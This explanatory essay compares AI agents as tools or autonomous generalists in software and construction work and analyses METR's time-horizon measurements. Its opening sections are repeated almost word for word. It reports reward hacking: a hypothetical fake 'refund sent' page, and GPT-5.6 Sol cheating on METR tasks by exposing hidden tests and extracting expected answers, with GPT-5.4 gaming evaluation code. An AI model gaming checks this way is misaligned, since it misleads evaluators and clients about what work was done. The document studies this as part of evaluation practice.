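# Tools or autonomous generalists: how far current AI systems get in software and construction projects

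## What separates a tool from an autonomous generalist

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, in response to text. AI companies increasingly sell these models as *agents*. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result, until it or a person ends the loop. Software developers use agents to write and repair programs. Researchers have also begun to try them on *construction-style tasks*, which means designing, documenting or assembling a physical or simulated structure such as a building, a machine part or a factory layout.

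Some people see current AI systems as specialised tools that quickly do the steps of a project after a person has divided it up. Others see them as autonomous generalists, or close to becoming that. A person gives an autonomous generalist a goal, whether a website or a footbridge, and that one system plans, does, checks and delivers the work. The two views differ on whether a system can work *end to end*, from a stated goal to an accepted result, without a human doing or correcting any step in between.

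### Where the contrast comes from

The words "tool" and "agent" entered this debate through an argument about safety. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligent machines. He complained that it assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

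Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably cause and which other actions would score well. An agent instead executes A. Since programmers can separate calculating from executing in practically all modern software, Karnofsky thought they could leave out the execution and keep most of the benefit.

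Ability plays no part in this definition. Karnofsky's tool could plan an entire city, so long as it printed the plan and stopped.

The essayist Gwern answered in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools of this kind would not last. Part of his case is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much one slow step limits a whole process. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast. The owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the machine improves.

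Gwern also argues that agents will think better than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem. He gives a short proof that an agent can never do worse than a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting does not help, since it can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool. In his economic argument, he expects users to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", and much of the present dispute over engineering work is about whether they are.

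*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the economic half of this argument to language models. It argues that laboratories make their systems agentic because users want it, and that training for effectiveness tends to produce agent-like behaviour whether or not the developers intend it.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubted that general capability needs a general agent. His model, "Comprehensive AI Services", consists of many services that each perform bounded tasks, including developing new services. Agents are one product among others. Using design engineering as his example of a planning task, he argues that high-level design breaks down into subtasks that do not resemble an agent's work, and he considers human oversight of this work valuable. On this model, a collection of AI tools could cover all of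 engineering without any single system being a generalist. But someone or something has to break the project down and assign the parts. The services are tools if a person does this, but if a program does it well, a client would have trouble distinguishing the collection from a generalist.

### How an agent works

Current coding systems are more than tools by Karnofsky's definition, because they execute actions. Willison (2026), a developer who keeps a running record of the field, describes coding agents as systems in which a language model repeatedly writes code and uses tools to compile, run or test it.

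The model is only one part of such a system. The software around it is the *harness*, or *scaffold*, which gives the model its tools, files, memory and rules for continuing. A session runs roughly like this:

1. A person states a goal. The harness combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends everything to the model.
2. The model returns text, part of which may be a *tool call*: a request in a fixed format to open a file, run a command or take a screenshot. The model cannot do any of these things itself. The harness does them.
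3. The harness adds the result, such as an error message, to the record of the session and sends the record back to the model, which produces its next request.
4. This repeats, hundreds or thousands of times on a long job.
5. The record eventually approaches the *context limit*, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness then performs *compaction*: it replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary so that the agent can go on.
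6. The agent submits its work when the model declares the job finished, or the harness ends the run because the time or money has run out.

Long projects differ from short ones most in their reliance on compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary. The model keeps no memory between calls, so a decision from the first hour is available in the thirtieth only if it is in the record, the summary or a file the agent saved. If the summary omits the reason for a decision, the agent may later undo that decision.

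The same model can succeed in a harness with good tools and fail in one with poor tools, so any measurement applies to the model and harness together. Usually, the model that did the work also assesses whether it is complete.

### The stages of a project

Suppose the owner of an eight-room guesthouse wants guests to book online. If AI is a tool, she hires a developer. He asks her about prices and refunds, chooses a database, and has the AI write a calendar page and then a payment form. He notices that two guests can book the same room at the same moment, has the AI fix this, and puts the site online. If AI is an autonomous generalist, she describes what she wants in a few sentences, answers a question about refunds, and comes back to a working site that prevents double bookings.

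An AI system may write every line of a project's code whether it is a tool or an autonomous generalist. The difference is who does the rest of the work, which engineers usually divide into stages.

| Stage | With a tool | With an autonomous generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements: what the work must do | The developer questions the owner and writes the rules; the system tidies the wording | The agent finds the open points and asks the owner about those that only she can settle |
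| Architecture: the main parts and how they connect | The developer chooses, perhaps from options that the system lists | The agent chooses, and its choices still hold when later parts arrive |
| Implementation: making the parts | The system writes each part on request | The agent writes all the parts, in an order that it planned |
| Integration: joining the parts | The developer connects calendar, payments and email, and reports each error to the system | The agent connects them and traces faults from one part to another |
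| Checking: looking for faults | The developer decides what to test; the system writes the tests | The agent thinks of the two simultaneous bookings that nobody mentioned |
| Acceptance: a responsible person approves the result | The developer reviews the site and sends parts back before the owner sees it | The owner tries the site and has nothing to send back |
| Maintenance: keeping it working | The developer notices a problem and asks for a patch | The agent notices that the payment company has changed its interface, and adapts the site without losing old bookings |

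A person decides whether to accept the finished work of both a tool and an autonomous generalist, so needing approval doesn't make a system a tool. A building contractor who works without supervision still needs the client's signature at the end.

Building projects go through comparable stages: the client's brief, the scheme, the detailed drawings, the coordination of beams with pipes and ducts, the inspections and the handover. Mistakes discovered late cost much more to fix, though, because a contractor cannot repair a poured foundation as cheaply as the guesthouse can repair its website after launch.

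Tests of agents rarely cover all seven stages. Most start from a *specification*, a statement of what the finished work must do, which a tester can check the work against. If the specification is exact enough, a person has already completed the requirements stage, and often part of the architecture, before the agent starts. Success on such a test is good evidence that the agent can handle implementation and integration, but weak evidence that it can decide what to build.

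Testers often score the finished work with *hidden tests*, checks that the agent could not see while working. Say there are 200 of them for the booking site. The *solve rate* is the share of attempts that meet the full acceptance standard, which here means passing all 200. When each task gets one attempt, researchers also call this rate *pass@1*. A *near miss* is a submission that fails the full standard but passes at least 90% of the hidden tests, here 180 or more. The percentage alone does not show whether a near miss needs ten minutes of repair or is the site that sells room 4 twice.

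Testers hide the checks partly because of *reward hacking*, which means passing a check without doing the work it is meant to measure. For example, a cancellation page that always displays "refund sent" but never refunds anything would pass a test that checks only for that message.

### Who holds which view

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), give the fullest recent statement of the tool view in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying and planning; executing covers design and implementation; and delivering covers testing, verification, integration and maintenance. They argue that AI has compressed execution but left deciding and delivering largely unchanged. They also argue that writing code was never the main constraint, citing a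 review in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on it, depending on the study.

They also distinguish two practices that outsiders tend to confuse. In "vibe coding", the user tells the agent what to do and reviews nothing. In "agentic engineering", which they consider the professional norm, people use agents "as a tool, with the human remaining in control and accountable for the output". They expect the engineer's job to become more like a crane operator's, with the machine doing the heavy lifting.

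Only part of this is a claim about what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor say today's systems are too unreliable for teams to ship critical code without testing and understanding it. But they also predict that people will stay at both ends however good the systems become. They reason that once an agent can make a certain kind of decision, that decision no longer gives any firm an advantage, and human effort moves to harder ones. They also think societies can choose to keep accountability through norms and law. If an agent built the guesthouse's site faultlessly, that would disprove the claim about reliability but not the rest of the argument.

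Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people are the slow part of the process and infer that people remain necessary. Gwern starts from nearly the same observation but infers that the reward for removing people keeps growing. I doubt a benchmark could settle this, because they disagree about what people will be willing to hand over to AI.

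## What separates a tool from an autonomous generalist

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, in response to text. AI companies increasingly sell these models as *agents*. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result each time, until it stops or someone stops it. Software developers use agents to write and fix programs. Researchers have also begun to try them on *construction-style tasks*, which means designing, documenting or assembling a physical or simulated structure such as a building, a machine part or a factory layout.

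Some people see current AI systems as specialised tools that quickly do the steps of a project after a person has divided it up. Others see them as autonomous generalists, or close to becoming that, where a person states a goal, whether a website or a footbridge, and one system plans, carries out, checks and delivers the work. The two views differ on whether the system can work *end to end*, from a stated goal to an accepted result, without a human doing or correcting any step in between.

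### Where the contrast comes from

The words "tool" and "agent" entered this debate through an argument about safety. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligent machines. He complained that it assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

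Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably cause and which other actions would score well. An agent executes A. Programmers can separate calculating from executing in practically all modern software, so Karnofsky thought they could leave out the execution and still have something extraordinarily useful.

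Ability plays no part in this definition. Karnofsky's tool could plan an entire city, so long as it printed the plan and stopped.

The essayist Gwern answered in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools of this kind would lose out to agents. Part of the case is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how far one slow step limits a whole process. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the whole by a factor of at most 1/*h*. The owner therefore gains more by removing the person as the machine improves. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so no improvement to the algorithm can make the system more than twice as fast.

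Gwern also argues that agents will think better than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem. Gwern's short proof is that an agent can always decline to act and so work as a tool, which means it can never do worse than one if it has enough data to learn when acting does not help. On the economic side, Gwern expects users to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". Much of the current dispute over engineering work is about whether agents are considerably worse than tools.

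The economic half of this argument is now also made about language models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that laboratories make their systems agentic because users want it, and that training for effectiveness tends to produce agent-like behaviour whether or not developers want it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubted that general capability requires a general agent. His model, "Comprehensive AI Services", consists of many services that perform tasks, including developing new services. Agents are one product among others. His example of a planning task is design engineering. He holds that high-level design breaks down into subtasks that do not resemble an agent's work, and he counts human oversight of such work as a source of value. On this model, a collection of AI tools could cover all of engineering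 without any single system being a generalist. But someone or something has to break the project down and pass the pieces around. The services are tools if a person does this, but if a program does it well, a client would have trouble distinguishing the collection from a generalist.

### How an agent works

Under Karnofsky's definition, current coding systems are not tools, because they execute actions. Willison (2026), a developer who keeps a running record of the field, describes coding agents as systems in which a language model writes code that tools then compile, run or test in a loop.

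The model is only one part of such a system. The software around it is the *harness*, or *scaffold*, which gives the model its tools, files, memory and rules for continuing. A session runs roughly like this:

1. A person states a goal. The harness combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends everything to the model.
2. The model returns text, part of which may be a *tool call*: a request in a fixed format to open a file, run a command or take a screenshot. The model cannot do any of these things itself. The harness does them.
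3. The harness adds the result, such as an error message, to the record of the session and sends the record back to the model, which produces its next request.
4. This repeats, hundreds or thousands of times on a long job.
5. The record eventually approaches the *context limit*, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness then performs *compaction*: it replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary so that the agent can go on.
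6. The agent submits its work when the model declares the job finished, or the harness ends the run because the time or money has run out.

Compaction matters mostly on long projects. The model keeps no memory between calls, so in the thirtieth hour the agent can use a decision from the first only if it is still in the record, in the summary, or in a file the agent saved. If the summary omits the reason for a decision, the agent may later undo it.

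The harness also affects how well the agent does. The same model can succeed with good tools and fail with poor ones, so any measurement applies to the model and harness together. The model that did the work usually also judges whether it is complete.

### The stages of a project

Suppose the owner of a guesthouse wants guests to book online. If AI is a tool, she hires a developer. He asks her about prices and refunds, chooses a database, and has the AI write a calendar page and a payment form. He notices that two guests who book at the same moment can both get the same room, asks the AI for a fix, and puts the site online. If AI is an autonomous generalist, she describes what she wants in a few sentences, answers a question about refunds, and comes back to a working site that prevents double bookings.

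The system may write every line of code in both versions. The versions differ in who does the rest of the work, which engineers usually divide into stages.

| Stage | With a tool | With an autonomous generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements: what the work must do | The developer questions the owner and writes the rules; the system tidies the wording | The agent finds the open points and asks the owner about those that only she can settle |
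| Architecture: the main parts and how they connect | The developer chooses, perhaps from options that the system lists | The agent chooses, and its choices still hold when later parts arrive |
| Implementation: making the parts | The system writes each part on request | The agent writes all the parts, in an order that it planned |
| Integration: joining the parts | The developer connects calendar, payments and email, and reports each error to the system | The agent connects them and traces faults from one part to another |
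| Checking: looking for faults | The developer decides what to test; the system writes the tests | The agent tests for the two simultaneous bookings that nobody mentioned |
| Acceptance: a responsible person approves the result | The developer reviews the site and sends parts back before the owner sees it | The owner tries the site and has nothing to send back |
| Maintenance: keeping it working | The developer notices a problem and asks for a patch | The agent detects that the payment company has changed its interface, and adapts the site without losing old bookings |

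With both a tool and an autonomous generalist, a person decides whether to accept the finished work. Needing that approval doesn't make a system a tool, since even a building contractor who works without supervision needs the client's signature at the end.

Buildings go through comparable stages, from the client's brief and the scheme to the detailed drawings, the coordination of beams with pipes and ducts, the inspections and the handover. But a mistake found late costs much more to fix in a building, for example after the contractor has poured the foundation, than on the guesthouse's website after launch.

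Tests of agents don't always cover all seven stages. Many begin from a *specification*, a statement of what the finished work must do, which testers use to check the result. If the specification is exact, a person has already completed the requirements stage, and often part of the architecture, before the agent starts. Success on such a test is good evidence that the agent can handle implementation and integration, but weak evidence that it can decide what to build.

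Testers often score the finished work with *hidden tests*, which are checks the agent could not see while working. Suppose the booking site has 200 of them. The *solve rate* is the share of attempts that meet the full acceptance standard, here all 200 tests. When each task gets one attempt, researchers also call this *pass@1*. A submission that fails the full standard but passes at least 90% of the hidden tests, here 180 or more, is a *near miss*. The percentage alone does not show whether a near miss may need ten minutes of repair or may be the site that sells room 4 twice.

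Testers hide the checks partly because of *reward hacking*, which means getting a check to pass without doing the work it is meant to measure. For example, a cancellation page that always displays "refund sent" but never issues a refund would pass a test that checks only for that message.

### Who holds which view

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make a detailed case for the tool view in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying and planning. Executing covers design and implementation. Delivering covers testing, verification, integration and maintenance. They argue that AI has compressed execution and left deciding and delivering largely unchanged. They also argue that writing code was never the main constraint, citing a 2019 summary of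 studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on it.

They also distinguish between two practices that are both called "vibe coding". In true "vibe coding", the user tells the agent what to do and doesn't review the output. In "agentic engineering", which they consider the norm among professionals, people use agents "as a tool, with the human remaining in control and accountable for the output". They expect the engineer's role to become like a crane operator's.

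Only part of this argument is about what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor say today's systems are too unreliable for teams to ship critical code without fully testing and understanding it, which evidence could prove wrong. But they also predict that people will stay at both ends of a project however good the systems become. They reason that once an agent can make a certain kind of decision, that decision stops giving any firm an advantage, and human effort moves to harder ones. They also think societies can choose to keep accountability through norms and law. If an agent built the guesthouse's site faultlessly, that would be evidence against their claim about reliability, but not against the rest of their argument.

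Gwern starts from nearly the same observation as Narayanan and Kapoor, that people are the slow part of the process. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that people remain necessary, but Gwern infers that the reward for removing them keeps growing. A benchmark probably cannot settle this disagreement, which is about what people will be willing to hand over to AI.

Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, has changed his mind about how well agents work. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), in October 2025 he expected a "decade of agents" but said of the existing ones, "They just don't work." He was still doing about 80% of his coding by hand in November, but in December agents did about 80% of it, and he thought they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". He continued to find faults, mostly in planning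 and checking: agents make a wrong assumption and build on it, do not ask for clarification, and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes him telling engineers who use agents, at a 2026 conference, "You're still responsible for your software just as before", which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, asks for reliability at or above the human level. *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), discusses five tasks that Marcus proposed in 2022, including writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and cooking in any kitchen.

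OpenAI's 2018 charter set out the generalist ambition, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI* (2026) declares that the goal has already been reached: "Long-horizon agents are functionally AGI", with coding agents as the first example. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, has a financial interest in that claim. The Decoder also cites an OpenAI developer who no longer writes code by hand and predicts that companies will soon lose track of their own codebases. If he is right, firms will give up the deep human understanding that Narayanan and Kapoor consider necessary for the whole job.

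### Three questions that can have different answers

The phrase "autonomous generalist" combines several properties that Morris and colleagues grade separately. They grade a system's performance (how well it does a task compared with skilled people) and its generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard). They grade autonomy on another scale, which has six levels: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but designers and users still choose the level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with stating exactly what role autonomy plays, but objects that the choice of benchmarks and any later revision remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it.

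For engineering projects, three questions follow.

Researchers usually measure the size of the work a person can hand over to an AI system by the time a skilled person would need to do it. A *long-horizon task* would take that person many hours, days or weeks. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a time horizon of eight hours might therefore finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes. Defenders of the tool view can accept that systems will handle longer tasks, but they should expect this mainly where a person has supplied an exact specification and a program can check the result. If the generalist view is right, systems should also handle longer tasks when given only a goal.

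*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats how long a system runs without help as a design decision, and shows how a developer can vary an agent's autonomy without changing its model or tools. It names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A long run without interruption may therefore mean that the agent is capable, or only that it is set never to pause for approval. Pausing can be the right choice. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask a person for help among the key prerequisites for generality, and the guesthouse owner would rather answer a question about refunds than discover that the agent guessed. The useful test is whether the agent finds and repairs its own mistakes as the run gets longer, as a generalist would. Karpathy's list of faults implies that early mistakes instead accumulate until someone has to throw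 work away.

One difference is how many fields the same system covers. A program that restarts a booking site after every crash may run unaided for years, but it does one tiny job in one field. A translation app covers almost any subject, but only one passage at a time. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as superhuman at a single task. Their scheme has only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in levels instead. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) goes further and counts the domains an agent can operate in separately from the types of task it can perform. That distinction is useful here because an agent might write software for hospitals,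 banks and architects but be unable to design a staircase.

On breadth, Narayanan and Kapoor expect most knowledge work to follow software's pattern, with AI taking over the middle of the work and people keeping the beginning and end. The generalist view predicts that a model that can finish a software project will also finish a mechanical or architectural one once it has the right tools. Evidence on breadth is the hardest to collect. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the "Levels of AGI" framework, finds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

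## Measuring the length of task AI can finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, publishes the best-known estimates of how long a task an AI agent can finish. Its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) relays in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also added more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse where the work required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology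 Review article.

Forty hours is enough for a small engineering project, so it matters what kind of forty hours METR means.

### How METR gets the figure

METR needed tasks easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025, and no single test covered that range. It therefore combined three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The easiest set has 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, contains machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers most of the range between them.

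One of the longest tasks is to write code that processes payments from different time zones and currencies without duplicating any. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the specification is 3,000 words long and that human experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions as the agent. They have about five years' relevant experience on average.
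2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the length is four hours. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time that a tester took while checking the task.
3. It chooses a harness for the model on a small practice set, then launches six independent runs on each task in a larger test set. Every run has a limit on time and on the amount of text.
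4. Software and people look for reward hacking, and reviewers settle the scores of suspicious runs.
5. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0%, and METR fits it against the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the fall. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two lowers the predicted success as much, on the log-odds scale, as going from ten hours to twenty.

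### A worked example

On the original suite, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points fix the whole curve. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 1 at the first point and 4 at the second, so

β = ln 4 / log₂(289/27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405

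Each doubling of the task's length therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.405, or almost exactly two-thirds. The formula gives a 43% chance of success for an 8-hour task and 22% for a 40-hour task.

Both results are rough. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. With the slope held fixed, that interval gives predicted success rates of 30% to 64% on the 8-hour task and 14% to 41% on the 40-hour task. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so the 40-hour result is mostly extrapolation.

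The drop from 289 minutes to 27 looks strange if one thinks of an agent as a worker who occasionally makes a fatal mistake. Suppose the risk of such a mistake is the same in every minute of human-equivalent work. The chance of getting through a task of length *t* is then 2^(−t/h). An agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would fail at a rate of about 0.24% per minute, and its 80% point would be

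t = 289 × ln(1/0.8) / ln 2 ≈ 93 minutes

The measured 80% point is less than a third of that. The two models disagree even more about long tasks:

| Human time for the task | METR's fitted curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for an AI. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which was close to its 50% horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some short tasks therefore lower the left end of the curve because the agent always fails them, and some long tasks raise the right end because it always completes them.

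The constant-rate model can be extended by giving each task its own constant failure rate. If these rates follow an exponential distribution, most are low and a few are high. The average success rate on tasks of length t is then 1/(1 + t/h), where h is the 50% point, so the 80% point is a quarter of h, or 72 minutes. A wider spread of rates lowers the 80% point further. The flat curve is therefore compatible with a constant failure rate within each task, provided that the rates differ enough between tasks.

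Errors in the data flatten the curve too. If METR labels a two-hour task as a twenty-minute one, an agent's failure on it counts as a failure on a short task. A faulty scoring program can reject a correct answer to a task of any length. Both kinds of error have occurred. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it changed the estimates of how long 26 tasks take humans, and it removed or rewrote other tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or an agent could easily game them.

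A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will finish a particular job. Retrying helps on tasks the agent sometimes completes, but not on those it always fails. A developer who has learned which tasks the agent always fails can avoid giving it those, but an agent working alone on a long project has to complete every task the project requires.

### From four minutes to a working week

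METR (2026) released the revised suite as Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The first five rows below show its January estimates for that suite, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
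| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. This change is small compared with the existing uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval in the table and says she does not take the 12 hours literally, even though she works at METR. Her colleague David Rein put it more bluntly, saying "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we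 really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

According to Lee, the interval is so wide at the top because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few tasks to set an upper limit. To measure a model, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

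The growth is easier to establish than any single value, though its rate depends on the starting year. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 196 days. Counting from 2023, it doubled every 131 days on the January suite and every 165 days on the old one. Counting from 2024, it doubled every 89 days on the January suite and every 109 days on the old one. METR attributes the faster growth on the January suite to lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

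Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's 50% horizon. It links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the growth for models up to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and says it has seen no sign of the growth levelling off.

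Forecasts from inside METR have tended to be too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40. Seven weeks later she called her software forecasts much too conservative. If METR's November figure of a working week holds up, the year will end near her 80th percentile, although METR used different tasks to get that figure.

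### Counting the runs in which an agent cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the January suite and got three different results. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with ReAct, a simple harness that alternates between reasoning and acting. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

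METR normally scores such runs as failures, which gives Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. Counting the runs as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Excluding them gives about 71 hours, according to *METR*, a summary on the website of the software vendor Tabbit, which adds that none of the three estimates is robust.

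Leaving out the runs in which Sol cheated probably overstates the model's ability. If Sol cheated mostly on tasks that it found hard, dropping those runs removes many that it would otherwise have failed. Scoring them as failures may understate its ability, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly without the loophole. The lowest figure is still the most relevant for a client, because someone who orders a payment system gets nothing from a program that has copied the answers to its own test.

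GPT-5.4 had a milder version of the same problem. It scored 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours if exploits counted, according to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a news item written largely by AI. METR thinks the wording of the harness's prompts also affects how often a model cheats. The June result therefore describes Sol in only one set-up. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR published it.

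### What the figure supports

METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. A horizon of 12 or 16 hours is therefore based on a few dozen tasks whose lengths are largely informed guesses. The November suite has longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes the times people need for them as estimates too.

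METR's timings also come from people who have never seen the code before. METR says this probably makes its tasks look longer than they would be for a professional who does equivalent work every day, and it compares a 2-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster.

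Naam's main evidence is data from AI companies about their own work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These tasks are long by the standards of a year earlier, but far shorter than a working week. Naam estimates that the length of task agents can finish with 80% success is about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that METR-style estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

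Those figures are estimates rather than measurements, because Naam's comparison uses a general index of AI capability to extend METR's results to newer models. The tenfold allowance for expertise also removes much of the gap. It would turn forty hours into four, which is not far above the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete about half the time. At the 80% success level, a three- or fourfold gap would remain. Messier work could plausibly explain the rest, because unclear instructions and broken tools can make a ten-minute task fail as easily as a long one.

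METR's tasks avoid most of that mess. They are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score the result. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR as saying that, unlike real work, the tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. METR's original paper also ranked tasks by such signs of messiness, and no model up to early 2025 succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. He also objects that METR measured how long the tasks take humans using a small, biased sample of its staff's peers.

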